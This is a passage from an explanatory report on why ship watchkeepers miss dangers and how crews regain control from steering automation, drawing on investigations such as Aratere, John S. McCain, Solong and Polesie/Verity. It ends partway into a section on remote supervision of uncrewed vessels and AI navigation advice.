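Other noises on the bridge did not wake the sleeping officers. Swedish and Danish shore stations called Kairit by radio and sent digital radio alerts, and the company and the Swedish station telephoned the ship. The chief officer, probably in deep sleep, did not wake. Dover's vessel traffic service (VTS) also failed to wake Emma Janneke's master by radio. The BNWAS may therefore be most useful for the alarm it sounds in other people's cabins. On Emma Janneke, even if the BNWAS had been on, its final alarm was unlikely to have woken anyone because of how it was set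 up.

### Boredom, fatigue, distraction and alcohol

An officer can lose track of a ship's progress for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Boredom comes from having too little to do, and a more varied task may help. Fatigue comes from lack of sleep, long hours or the time of day, and requires rest. Paperwork or conversation can distract an officer. Alcohol impairs judgement as well as making people sleepy, so a drunk officer may navigate badly even while awake.

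Fatigue was the main concern on Kairit. The chief officer had been awake from about 07:00 until the ship left port at 22:00, and then had at most two hours' rest before a seven-hour watch. He fell asleep at about 05:40, more than 22 hours after getting up. His records met the international rest requirements. Without information about how well he had slept on earlier days, MSIU could not establish whether he was chronically tired, but it considered his work schedule a contributing factor.

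Tiredness can also affect officers who stay awake. In 2022 the ferry Commodore Goodwill collided with the fishing vessel L'Ecume II off Jersey, killing three fishermen. The Bahamas Maritime Authority found that shift patterns had left the ferry's crew short of sleep (Davies, 2026, *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*). The authority also criticised a "normalised" culture of not integrating lookouts into the bridge team.

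The clearest case of distraction in these investigations happened ashore. At 02:37 on the night BBC Marmara grounded, an alert at the Stornoway coastguard station showed that the ship had left the recommended route. The operator acknowledged it but did not call the ship, which appeared to be returning to the route. The ship then missed a radio report due at about 02:43, and the operator did not follow up because they were helping a colleague with a rescue near Aberdeen.

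The operator had moved from quiet monitoring to a busier task and become absorbed in it. MAIB found that Stornoway's light traffic gave operators little stimulation, and that staff had no training in how distraction affects monitoring. An operator could monitor for three hours or more, although 20 to 40 minutes was ideal. Shore staff can catch an officer's lapse, but they are prone to the same lapses themselves.

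On BBC Marmara, the second officer had been drinking, was alone and under personal stress, and was approaching the hours between 3 and 5 a.m., when the body's drive to sleep is strongest. Investigators can establish that each of these factors was present, but they can rarely show how much each contributed, because they can't rerun the watch without one of them.

### Responding to an alarm without paying attention

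The general cargo ship Lysblink Seaways ran aground on the west coast of Scotland in February 2015. Its bridge navigational watch alarm system was off, but a radar alarm sounded every six minutes. The officer of the watch, who had been drinking, reset it each time and did not correct the ship's course.

The radar alarm sounded twice as often as a BNWAS on its longest setting, but it showed only that someone on the bridge could still press a button. A BNWAS likewise checks for presence and some ability to respond. An officer can pass either check without looking out of the window, knowing where the ship is or otherwise paying attention to the navigation.

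Watchkeepers can even answer a call or change course without understanding the danger. Priscilla's officer of the watch answered two spoken warnings from shore authorities but did too little to avoid the grounding. BBC Marmara's second officer eventually responded to the cross-track alarm by changing course, but was snoring about half an hour later. When Kairit entered a traffic lane without making the required turn, the Swedish vessel traffic service called, and the chief officer replied and altered course. The operator thought the chief officer sounded tired, and within about an hour the chief officer was asleep.

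A better check could ask the officer a question that requires looking at the situation, such as the distance to the next turn or the bearing of a particular ship. The answer would be stronger evidence of attention, but the question would interrupt the officer and could become another routine. Officers already silence alarms they consider a nuisance, and a question every few minutes in heavy traffic could distract them from the ships outside.

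### Solong and Stena Immaculate, 2025

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong struck the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the Humber Estuary in England. The collision killed Mark Pernia, an able seaman on Solong, and released aviation fuel, which caught fire. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), Solong had been on almost the same heading since about 01:30. Its master took over as the lone watchkeeper at 07:00, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Solong hit the tanker at 09:47 at about 16 knots.

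Reported visibility in the area varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles. At 16 knots, Solong would cover two miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in less than a minute. The interim report does not state what caused the collision or how visible the tanker was from Solong's bridge. MAIB was still investigating subjects including watchkeeping on both ships, fatigue, crew numbers and the use of the area as an anchorage. It appears that MAIB had not published its final report by early December 2026.

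The criminal trial ended sooner, in February 2026, when a London jury convicted the master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecutor told the court that Solong had been on course to hit the tanker for more than 30 minutes, DW reported. At 16 knots, that is at least eight nautical miles. Motin claimed that he knew the tanker was ahead and pressed the wrong button when he tried to turn off the autopilot, according to The Independent. He denied being asleep or away from the bridge.

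In the sentencing remarks for *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) considered whether the master had failed to keep a proper lookout and not realised that a collision was coming, or had been aware of the tanker and then failed to steer clear or raise the alarm. The judge preferred the first explanation and sentenced the master to six years in prison.

The judge also found that Motin had knowingly broken international rules by routinely operating without a BNWAS, and called him "a serious accident waiting to happen". He did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, because that would have been speculative. If Motin was awake and on the bridge, as he maintained, he could have kept resetting the alarm without noticing the tanker.

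### MAIB's call to rethink watchkeeping

In July 2025 MAIB (2025) published its annual report for 2024. Andrew Moll, then chief inspector, wrote that serious collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of declining. All at Sea's *MAIB Publishes Annual Report 2024* quotes him as attributing the 2021 Baltic collision between the cargo ship Scot Carrier and the barge Karin Høj, which killed two people, to "poor watchkeeping practices". He cited three other collisions, including Solong's, as signs of a need to "radically rethink" the human role.

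Watchkeeping requires people to monitor, but "humans do not make good monitors", Moll wrote, and they are often reluctant to use alerts that would warn them of trouble. MAIB intended to explore this reluctance in future investigations, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

The vigilance research supports the general claim. The Solong collision is weaker support because MAIB was still investigating it when Moll cited it. It is also hard to tell how much of the problem is bad practice and how much is a job that doesn't suit people. Leaving the watch alarm off breaks the rules, but a crew that has to reset it 20 to 80 times during a quiet watch has a reason to dislike it. Moll's two observations also make it harder to choose a remedy. Poor monitoring is a reason to rely more on alerts or AI lookout systems,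 but the same people may silence or ignore them.

MAIB does not appear to have published an annual report for 2025, although it has released accident figures. It logged 1,521 occurrences that year, 880 of them involving merchant ships, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*. Five of the merchant ship cases were "very serious", a category that includes deaths and the loss of a ship. The totals do not show how many cases involved an inattentive watchkeeper, so they are not evidence for or against Moll's argument.

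### Comparing the remedies

#### A second person on the bridge

Posting a lookout is the only remedy here that could help with all four causes of inattention. A lookout can notice that the officer of the watch is asleep, drunk or heading for an island and, unlike an alarm, can't be switched off. MAIB argues that a second person reduces the risk of depending on the officer alone.

Whether a second person on the bridge helps depends on what that person does. The visitors to BBC Marmara's bridge drank with the second officer. Ruyter's chief officer was worried about the master's drinking and had warned the master about it, but did not feel able to tell the company. On Kairit, the chief officer sent his lookout to do a safety round, which was routine on loaded voyages. MSIU considered this more a sign of competing demands than of complacency. A lookout needs permission to challenge the officer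 and should have no other work during the watch.

Crew numbers are the main obstacle to posting a lookout. Kairit had eight people, the legal minimum for the ship, and only eight cabins. BBC Marmara had 12 people, four more than its legal minimum, but the crew still believed they could not both provide a lookout and keep up with maintenance. Hiring another person may therefore not put a lookout on the bridge unless the company also lets some maintenance wait.

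#### Enforced rest

When two officers share the watches, each must cover 12 hours a day at sea. A third officer reduces this to eight. Kairit's master and chief officer also worked in port, often outside their planned hours. After the incident, the company added a third watchkeeping officer to the crew, and MSIU recommended a plan to ensure officers get enough good sleep.

Rest addresses the cause of fatigue before anyone falls asleep, but it is hard to enforce. World Maritime University research cited by MAIB describes a "culture of adjustment" in which seafarers alter their records to show compliance. Even honest records of off-duty hours may not show whether an officer slept. A company could delay departure or have another officer take the first watch after a long day in port, but these measures take time or require more officers. Even a well-rested officer may be inattentive because of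 boredom, distraction or alcohol.

#### Alarms that are harder to switch off

Taking the BNWAS key off the bridge would stop a junior officer from disabling the alarm, but not the master, who keeps the key and may be the person on watch, as on Solong and Emma Janneke. A record that the company can inspect would be a better safeguard. MAIB suggested periodic checks of voyage data recordings, which could show whether the alarm was on and a lookout was present during ordinary voyages. Kairit's company has made BNWAS checks compulsory in its audits, but an audit in port may not show what crews do at sea.

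Movement sensors or links to the radar and ECDIS could remove the need for most manual resets, which are the main reason to turn off the alarm. They might also make the alarm easier to reset without paying attention, since a restless officer could trigger a sensor without looking ahead. They are probably still worth using to detect sleep or an empty bridge, because an alarm that resets too easily is better than one that is off.

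#### Steering by hand near land

On 1 October 2020 the skipper of the Norwegian fishing vessel Stian-Andre fell asleep while approaching Øksfjord. An automatic system was steering along a planned route and required nothing from him. The vessel hit a fish farm and later sank at the quay, after the crew had left safely. *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre outside Øksfjord* (Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority, 2021) attributes his falling asleep to lack of sleep, the time of day and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

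The investigators thought that steering by hand near port would help prevent a skipper from falling asleep, because it demands more attention, but they did not formally recommend it. This fits the research on boredom, since hand steering replaces monitoring with a task that needs constant small actions. But someone has to be awake to switch to hand steering. Kairit's chief officer and BBC Marmara's second officer both fell asleep while the autopilot was on, so a rule that took effect close to shore might have come too late for them.

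Hand steering also occupies the person doing it. On a small fishing vessel with a clear view ahead, the skipper may be able to steer and keep a lookout at the same time. On a larger ship, an OOW alone at the wheel would have less time for radar, traffic and position checks, so a helmsman would have to steer. That would put a second person on the bridge, which may be more useful than the hand steering itself.

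## Taking back control from the automation

An officer who is awake and has noticed that something is wrong still has to get the ship back from the automation. A takeover has four steps. The officer notices that the ship is not doing what it should, diagnoses the reason, gains control of the rudder or engines, and has to finish while the ship still has time to respond. All four have to fit into the time before the ship reaches the danger:

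noticing + diagnosing + gaining control + ship's response ≤ time to the danger

At 13 knots a ship covers about 800 metres in two minutes. Suppose a shoal lies 800 metres ahead and the ship needs one minute to turn clear of it. The crew then has one minute for the first three steps: noticing the problem, working out what has happened and finding the right control. If noticing takes 30 seconds, 30 seconds remain for the other two.

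Lookouts and watch alarms can help a crew notice a problem sooner, but they do little to speed up the steps that follow. On the New Zealand ferry Aratere, the captain noticed an unexpected turn in about half a minute, and the crew then spent another minute trying to steer.

### Aratere, 2024

Aratere left Picton for Wellington on the evening of 21 June 2024 with 48 people on board and ran aground in Titoki Bay within ten minutes. Its operator, Interislander, had replaced the steering control system three weeks earlier, and the ship had made 83 crossings since then, according to TAIC's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204 Passenger and freight ferry Aratere Grounding Titoki Bay, Picton* (2026).

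Two captains were on the bridge. The night master was in command and supervising a relieving master, who was getting to know the ship again and directing its movements. At 21:26:01 they engaged the autopilot in "course mode", which holds a course and corrects for drift but does not begin a planned turn until someone presses "execute". The relieving master pressed "execute" at about 21:26:30, expecting a 3-degree turn to starboard.

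The ship had passed the waypoint for the small turn 36 seconds earlier, and the system had automatically moved on to the next waypoint, where the plan called for a 34-degree turn. According to these times, the ship passed the first waypoint a few seconds before the autopilot was on, so pressing "execute" could not have produced the small turn. The autopilot applied 9 degrees of starboard rudder and began turning the ship towards the shore.

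This was a narrow kind of mode confusion. The relieving master knew the autopilot was on and which mode it was in, but not which turn it was ready to make. The system waited for a person's approval, but the person approved a different turn from the one intended. A screenshot from about the time the night master noticed the turn shows the next course, 73.8 degrees, on the electronic chart display (ECDIS).

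The two captains had not agreed before departure how to use the autopilot, and they discussed its modes while the ship was passing the waypoint. TAIC thought that announcing the step aloud would have given the night master a better chance of noticing that the ship had already passed the waypoint. The night master was also both supervising the relieving master and checking the navigation. The officer of the watch (OOW), who would normally have checked it, was handling the radio.

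#### Two minutes and twenty seconds

| Event | Time after pressing "execute" | Distance covered at a steady 13 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Night master notices the turn | 31 s | 210 m |
| Night master orders both engines full astern | 73 s | 490 m |
| First propeller starts turning astern | 94 s | 630 m |
| Emergency tillers take over the rudders | 96 s | 640 m |
| Ship has stopped, aground | 140 s | Less than 940 m, because the ship slowed |

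The night master noticed the turn and immediately told the helmsman to take the wheel and steer hard to port. The helmsman pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control. The OOW ran over and pressed the button again, with the same result. The night master then tried to take control at another console and failed too.

The new system transferred control between two stations only if their rudder orders were within 2 degrees of each other. The autopilot initially ordered about 9 degrees of starboard rudder, so even a wheel in the central position was outside that limit. Turning the wheel hard to port, the natural response to the emergency, made the difference much larger. The helmsman could have taken control only by first turning the wheel towards the shore.

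The crew had two ways around the limit. Holding down the button at the wheel for five seconds would have forced the transfer, but neither the crew nor Interislander's managers knew this. The ship also had two small tillers, connected directly to the steering gear, that overrode every other station. The crew used these, but only about 65 seconds after the night master noticed the turn. The rudders moved to port, and the ship stopped on the seabed 44 seconds later.

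If the helmsman had taken five seconds to reach the wheel and another five to hold down the button, the crew would have had control of the rudders 41 seconds after the turn began instead of 96. At 13 knots, the ship travels almost 370 metres in those 55 seconds, about twice its length. TAIC judged it "very likely" (its term for a probability above 90%) that a crew trained on both the 2-degree limit and the forced takeover would have prevented the grounding. That seems reasonable, because the crew reacted quickly and tried the right button several times.

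Going astern was a sensible second choice, but the port propeller took 21 seconds to start turning astern, and the starboard one, which was on reduced power because of a gearbox problem, took 38. The ship was still moving at about 8 knots when it crossed the ten-metre depth line. Nobody was hurt, and the hull did not leak.

#### Why the crew did not know the system

The old steering system had allowed transfers whatever the positions of the controls. Aratere's crew usually lined up the controls first anyway, which is good practice because it prevents a sudden turn when the new station takes over. Routine transfers therefore seldom revealed the new system's limit. Some of the crew described an earlier transfer problem, and they had reported numerous alarms since the refit. Managers ashore assured them the system was safe and were still working on the problem when the ship grounded.

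Interislander considered the new system a like-for-like replacement, which was true of its technical specification but not of how the crew had to use it. The first project manager had listed manufacturer training as a requirement, but nobody acted on this, and the contract with the manufacturer, Kongsberg, excluded on-site assistance. A technician gave one master a five-minute handover during sea trials and also sailed on three passages to help. That master passed the information on to others when possible, but was not on board when the ship grounded.

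Some of the crew tried to learn from the manual, but it was generic and did not describe the settings on their ship. A contractor had recommended a ship-specific manual, but nobody had acted on the recommendation. The crew had not held an emergency steering drill on the new system. A drill that began with the autopilot turning one way and the wheel pointing the other would have exposed the problem in safe water.

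The limit caused trouble again on 3 July 2025, as Aratere approached the entrance to Tory Channel. As in 2024, the transfer failed when the crew switched from autopilot to manual steering. One rudder changed over, but the other stayed under the autopilot. This time the ship had room to recover, and the crew broke off the approach and regained control of both rudders.

Kongsberg then widened the limit from 2 degrees to 15 and added console messages showing the system's state. A wheel in the central position could now take over from an autopilot ordering 9 degrees of rudder, but a wheel already hard to port still could not, so the crew would need to know about the five-second press. In tests after the grounding, the forced takeover worked at the wheel but not as expected at the consoles on the bridge wings.

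### John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The crew believed they had lost steering, but the steering was working the whole time.

#### How the steering moved to another station

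The captain had reason to distrust the ship's touch-screen navigation system. Miller, Rose and colleagues reported for ProPublica that it had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering. After another false alarm at about 04:35, he ordered the crew to switch the steering to backup manual mode. He and two other captains preferred this mode in crowded waters because it had fewer automated functions.

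Backup manual mode also let any station take the steering without the other's agreement. The normal, computer-assisted mode guarded against accidental transfers by requiring sailors at both stations to confirm them. The designers left this safeguard out of backup manual mode so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain chose that mode because he distrusted the automation, and his choice made an accidental transfer easier.

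The helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times before. At about 05:20 he was struggling to control both the steering and the speed, so the captain ordered him to keep the steering and pass control of the speed to a sailor at the next station, the lee helm. During this change, someone also transferred the steering to the lee helm. All three sailors involved denied doing so. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the transfer to an unintentional action by a member of the watch, not a malfunction.

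The helmsman turned the wheel, but the ship did not respond, and at 05:20:39 he reported a loss of steering. Each sailor's screen showed which station had control, but only in a small box with green text slightly larger than ordinary 12-point type, and neither sailor noticed it.

#### Why the ship turned left

One of the two reasons the destroyer initially turned left was that nobody was correcting for the current once steering had moved to the lee helm. The helmsman had been using a little right rudder to do this, according to TSIB's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the report by Singapore's transport investigators.

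The second reason was that the ship's two propeller shafts were running at different speeds. They normally changed speed together because the crew had linked, or "ganged", the throttles, but the throttles became unlinked while the crew was transferring them one at a time. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. The starboard propeller kept pushing, which swung the bow to the left. About two minutes before the collision, the ordered speeds were 44 revolutions a minute for the port shaft and 87 for the starboard shaft. By 05:23 the ship was turning half a degree every second.

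The captain saw that the rudders were at zero while the ship was turning sharply. The reading was correct, but he and his second-in-command were looking for a steering fault, which seemed plausible because the system had produced many steering alarms before. According to NTSB findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, nobody on the bridge was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. The bridge team therefore missed the mismatched throttles.

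#### The red button

The helm had a large red button that would have immediately returned steering control to the helm. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision. Many of the crew thought the button sent control to the emergency steering station at the stern, but it gave control to the station where someone pressed it.

At 05:23:01 a sailor at the stern pressed the red button there, as ordered. Someone on the bridge, meaning to help, then pressed the other red button, which returned steering control to the bridge. The stern station regained control at 05:23:27, and Alnic MC hit the destroyer 31 seconds later.

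The rudders swung hard to the left during these exchanges, and the official accounts differ on why. The US Naval Safety Command says the stern station already had 33 degrees of left rudder set when it took over, unknown to the helmsman there. TSIB describes a steering test in which the crew deliberately turned the rudder 33 degrees to port, while the NTSB called the movement inadvertent. If the Naval Safety Command is right, a limit like Aratere's would have blocked the transfer, because the control at the stern did not match the rudder's position.

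The helmsman's report came 3 minutes and 19 seconds before the collision. For the first 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the report, no one who was trying to steer had control of the steering. The crew did not announce the problem by radio, so the tanker's master had little information. He thought the destroyer would pass ahead, and the NTSB concluded that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid the collision.

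#### What the Navy changed

The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. It also asked the Navy to write proper instructions for transferring control and to require sailors to show they could do it. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsman had received an hour of instruction at most, and the procedures on the bridge did not explain transfers between stations.

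The NTSB also criticised the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships. This criticism is mostly about timing, because the Navy's instructions after the accident required captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, as McCain's captain had ordered. Doing this an hour earlier in open water would have left time to discover a mistake.

The Navy told Miller and colleagues that it would put physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ones. Physical throttles should help with the mismatch, because a sailor can see and feel that one lever is farther forward than the other. They would not by themselves show who controls the steering.

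### Manawanui, 2024

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, made a similar mistake about who or what was steering. On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu, in Samoa. The autopilot was still engaged and keeping the ship on a course towards land, so the ship did not respond as the crew expected when they tried to turn away. They concluded that thruster control had failed. Manawanui ran onto the reef, caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

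The navy's court of inquiry found that a series of human errors had left the autopilot on. The procedure for a thruster failure should have led the crew to check whether the ship was under manual control, and the autopilot panel would have shown that it was not. The inquiry's final report listed twelve contributing factors, including shortcomings in training, planning and supervision.

On both naval ships, the crew noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it. When a ship does not respond to the controls, a part may be broken, or another station or the autopilot may have control. It makes sense to check who or what has control first, because that takes only a few seconds. Treating the problem as a breakdown leads the crew to use emergency procedures and backup equipment, which take longer and can add new errors.

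This check also makes sense if breakdowns are common. Suppose that nine out of ten apparent steering failures are real, that the check takes three seconds and that a wrong diagnosis wastes two minutes. Over ten incidents, the check takes 30 seconds in total and saves two minutes. These figures are illustrative, and three seconds can matter in narrow waters, but the check would have been well worth the time on John S. McCain.

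### Polesie and Verity, 2023

A person outside the ship can also intervene if there is time. A vessel traffic service (VTS) on shore contacted both the bulk carrier Polesie and the cargo ship Verity before they collided in the German Bight on 24 October 2023. Verity sank within minutes, and five of its seven crew died.

MAIB's *collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) describes a slow approach in good visibility, in which no other traffic or hazard prevented either ship from keeping clear. Polesie was heading west at 11 knots and Verity roughly north-west at 8. Verity had Polesie on its starboard side, so the collision regulations required Verity to keep out of the way.

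#### The passing distances the officers accepted

Thirty-two minutes before the collision, Polesie's Automatic Identification System (AIS) predicted that the ships would pass 0.19 nautical miles (about 350 metres) apart. Twelve minutes before the collision, the prediction was 0.11 miles (about 200 metres), slightly more than Polesie's length of 190 metres. Court judgments have suggested a minimum passing distance of one mile when crossing ahead of another ship and half a mile when passing in opposite directions. From the time Verity entered the traffic lanes, the predicted distance never exceeded 0.53 miles.

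Both officers seem to have considered this acceptable. Verity's chief officer told the VTS he intended to keep his course and speed. He apparently expected Polesie to make its planned turn to port, after which Verity could have passed about 0.7 miles ahead. But Polesie went past its turning point and stayed on the same heading for more than four minutes. Its chief officer then began the turn with a series of small autopilot adjustments, which are hard to see from another ship.

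Polesie's equipment could have alerted the chief officer earlier, but the closest-approach alarms on both radars were off. He selected Verity on the radar only after the VTS had called him, when the ships were 0.83 miles apart. In his standing orders, the master told officers to call him if they had doubts about another ship, preferably while it was still more than five miles away, but the chief officer called him only after the collision.

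#### Two calls from the shore

| Time before the collision | Distance between the ships | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min 19 s | Just under 1.3 miles | VTS assistant calls Verity |
| 3 min 2 s | 0.9 miles | Verity begins turning to starboard |
| 2 min 33 s | 0.8 miles | Polesie's chief officer begins ordering a larger turn to port |
| About 1 min 40 s | About 0.5 miles | VTS supervisor calls Polesie and tells it to turn to starboard |
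| 1 min 10 s | 0.4 miles | Polesie's chief officer puts the rudder hard to starboard |

In the first call, the VTS assistant asked Verity's chief officer what he intended to do and reminded him of the rules. He agreed to turn to starboard and pass behind Polesie. The assistant then told Polesie's chief officer, who replied that he would go "a little to starboard". But half a minute after Verity began its turn, Polesie's chief officer started turning farther to port.

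The assistant spoke conversationally and did not use the standard word "warning", which might have conveyed how serious the situation was. The radio channel was also poorly suited to resolving a misunderstanding because it was duplex, so ships could hear the shore station but not each other. Polesie's chief officer therefore did not hear Verity's officer say that he would hold his course and then change his mind.

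The supervisor made the second call when it became clear that Polesie was turning to port, saying urgently, "Do not come to port side". Polesie's chief officer switched to hand steering and ordered full starboard rudder. This stopped the turn to port within about 15 seconds, and the ship then began swinging to starboard with Verity close ahead. Seven seconds before the collision, the chief officer put the rudder hard to port again.

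MAIB concluded that the ships were by then so close that outside intervention was counterproductive, but that the instruction was forceful enough to make Polesie's officer comply. His original turn might not have worked, because Verity was turning towards the same water. But the call made him reverse that turn when there was no time to complete another, since Polesie needed about two minutes to turn 90 degrees at full rudder and had 70 seconds left.

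The first call left enough time for both ships to respond. Verity could turn 90 degrees in 56 seconds, based on data from its sister ship, and Polesie had time to make its two-minute turn twice. Only Verity could realistically have stopped, since it needed just over two minutes from 10 knots, while Polesie needed more than eight. An early and obvious turn by either ship could have prevented the collision if both officers had understood the plan.

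#### Why the first call came so late

The VTS system could warn of ships predicted to pass within half a mile of each other. Staff had muted the sound because small vessels set it off so often, but a warning still appeared on the screen. They had no formal guidance on what to do about a worrying passing distance and relied on experience to decide when to step in. In their experience, small ships such as Verity often gave way late, which was a reason to wait.

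In its own review, the VTS authority concluded that it had no further chance to intervene once the ships were a mile apart. The ships reached that distance about 80 seconds after the first call began. Speaking to Verity took the assistant almost all of that time, leaving little to speak to Polesie or check that both officers were doing what they had agreed.

The VTS was also one assistant short that night, which was not unusual. MAIB found that the staff on duty were experienced and followed their procedures for handling the absence, but it could not question them about their decisions. It also had little opportunity to find out why Polesie's chief officer acted as he did. Verity's master and chief officer had died, and Verity was too small to be required to carry a voyage data recorder. The recordings show that the second call affected Polesie's steering, but not what its chief officer thought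 would happen next. The German investigators who assisted MAIB have announced a supplementary statement.

#### When outside advice helps

Intervening from shore is easier when only one ship has to move. Dover Coastguard had 23 minutes to warn the tanker Ovit about the Varne Bank, a fixed hazard. When two ships are on a collision course, the person ashore has to predict what both officers will do, and advice to one can conflict with a manoeuvre the other has already started.

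Even a timely radio call can mislead an officer. In December 2013 the cargo ship Paula C collided with the bulk carrier Darya Gayatri in the Dover Strait. Paula C's officer had avoided a fishing vessel and was already unsure what to do when Dover Coastguard called. MAIB found that the call was timely and well-intended but almost certainly influenced the officer to take action that turned the ship towards Darya Gayatri.

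Under German rules, VTS staff should give advice early enough for ships to resolve the danger themselves, and should not intervene once they can no longer analyse the ships' manoeuvres. But an operator watching two ships 0.4 miles apart may feel unable to stay silent. A minimum distance for the first call would help more than a stricter rule about the last one. If the assistant had called when the ships were 2.5 miles apart, about 12 minutes before the collision, there would have been time for a second conversation.

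MAIB recommended that the German authority review its use of duplex channels and give staff better guidance on radio phrases and on dealing with ships close to each other. Calling ships earlier would also have drawbacks. A VTS that called every pair of ships with a small predicted passing distance would make many unnecessary calls, and officers might begin to treat the calls as nuisance alarms.

### Which remedy fits which failure

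| Case | Step that failed | Remedy most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Aratere, 2024 | Gaining control | Training on the new system, including the forced takeover |
| Aratere, 2025 | Gaining control, but with room to recover | A wider limit and a message explaining why a transfer has failed |
| John S. McCain | Diagnosing, then gaining control | A prominent display of who has control, and an override the crew understands |
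| Manawanui | Diagnosing | A check of the autopilot before treating the problem as a breakdown |
| Polesie and Verity | Recognising the danger early, which left too little time | Earlier action by both officers and an earlier call from the VTS |

#### Training

Training could have helped in all of these cases, but only if it covered emergency conditions. Aratere's crew had transferred the steering many times, usually with the controls lined up. Repeating that exercise would have made them more confident without teaching them about the limit. A useful drill would start with the autopilot turning the ship and give the crew a few seconds to stop the turn.

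The drill also has to include more than one person. On John S. McCain, sailors at two stations pressed their red buttons within seconds of each other, and each press made sense to the person who did it. They needed to practise together, with one person taking control and the others leaving their buttons alone.

People forget their training, and some join a ship between courses. Several sailors on John S. McCain had come from a ship with different controls. A crew should therefore not have to remember a hidden function, such as a five-second press, if the equipment can show it on the screen.

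#### A display of who has control

A clear display of which station or automatic system is steering helps the crew diagnose the problem faster and needs little training. Everyone on the bridge should be able to see it, because one person may have control by accident while another is trying to find out who has it. John S. McCain had such an indicator, but it was too small to attract attention.

When a transfer fails, the display should also give the reason. On Aratere, the system gave no clear feedback, so three people tried variations of the same action. A message telling the helmsman to hold the button for five seconds could have saved most of a minute. Such a message would have helped less with the original mistake, because the next course was already on the screen and nobody acted on it. The two captains needed instead to read out the coming turn before pressing "execute".

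#### A single override

An override lets an officer regain steering control by pressing one button, without knowing whether the autopilot, another station or a software fault caused the problem. This is its main advantage over better displays. But both Aratere and John S. McCain already had an override, and their crews used it late or misunderstood it.

Making control easier to take also makes it easier to take by accident. John S. McCain's backup mode let one station take the steering without the other's agreement, which would be useful in battle but caused confusion on an ordinary night. Aratere's new system had the opposite weakness, because the 2-degree limit that prevented sudden rudder movements during routine transfers also kept the crew from stopping a dangerous turn.

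The two needs are compatible if routine and emergency transfers work differently. A routine transfer can require that the controls match and that both stations confirm. An emergency button can work without either condition, provided that it is hard to press by mistake, always gives control to the person pressing it, and shows everyone else what has happened. It should also keep the rudder where it is until that person moves the wheel, so that a forgotten setting like the one reported at John S. McCain's stern station cannot turn the ship.

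#### More time

None of these remedies helps if the ship can no longer respond. Crews can give themselves more time by changing controls before they enter narrow or crowded water, slowing down, and keeping farther from hazards. Slowing from 13 knots to 8 increases the time to cover 800 metres from two minutes to just over three. But a slower ship may respond less readily to its rudder and drift more in a current, which can reduce the gain.

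The officers on Polesie and Verity had enough time to act for most of the approach. Each could have made a large turn ten minutes before the collision without help from the VTS or any change to the equipment. Turning would have delayed the ships by a few minutes, and according to MAIB both had ample time to complete their voyages.

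## Supervising uncrewed ships and AI navigation advice

When the autopilot kept control of Aratere's rudders, the crew could run to another set of controls on the same bridge. An operator ashore supervising an uncrewed vessel has only the information its sensors transmit and the controls that work over the communications link. In another new arrangement, the officer of the watch (OOW) stays on the bridge while an artificial intelligence (AI) system detects objects or suggests how to avoid them.

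### What each person sees, decides and can override

Many plans for uncrewed ships put the operator in a remote operations centre, a control room ashore. Man and Persson, who studied future centres for electric ferries, describe a shift from controlling a vessel directly to supervising it, possibly with several other vessels at once. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators lack the physical cues available on board and so depend more on the technology. An officer on board may feel the ship slow down or start to roll differently. A remote operator learns of such a change only if a sensor measures it and the display shows it clearly.

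AI advice on a crewed bridge can look much like an ordinary route. For *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, Madsen and colleagues tested a mock-up of an AI navigation aid in a ship simulator. A second electronic chart display (ECDIS) showed the officer's own ship as a double circle and the suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line. The aid advised either taking a new route with waypoints or keeping the present course and speed. Simpler products, often called AI or electronic lookouts, detect objects and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the officer.

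| | Operator ashore | Officer on board with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Images and data that the vessel transmits | The sea, the ship's own instruments and the AI system's detections or suggested route |
| Decides | When to step in, and sometimes whether to approve a route | Whether to follow, change or ignore the advice |
| Can override | The vessel's steering and speed, if the link works | The advice, by not following it, and the autopilot, with the usual controls |
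| If the person does nothing | The vessel continues as programmed | The ship continues as before |

The AI system cannot turn the ship without approval from the officer on board, which seems safer. But advice to keep the present course requires no action, so an officer who does nothing looks the same as one who agrees. The same is true of a planned turn under track control.

### Two collisions with small survey craft

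On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat ran over a research craft on Lake Erie at about 20 knots. The craft, a 16-foot SeaTrac SP-48, belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It was holding its position automatically, returning to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. Its pilot was supervising it from home with the navigational cameras off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The motorboat's operator had minor injuries, and the research craft was a total loss.

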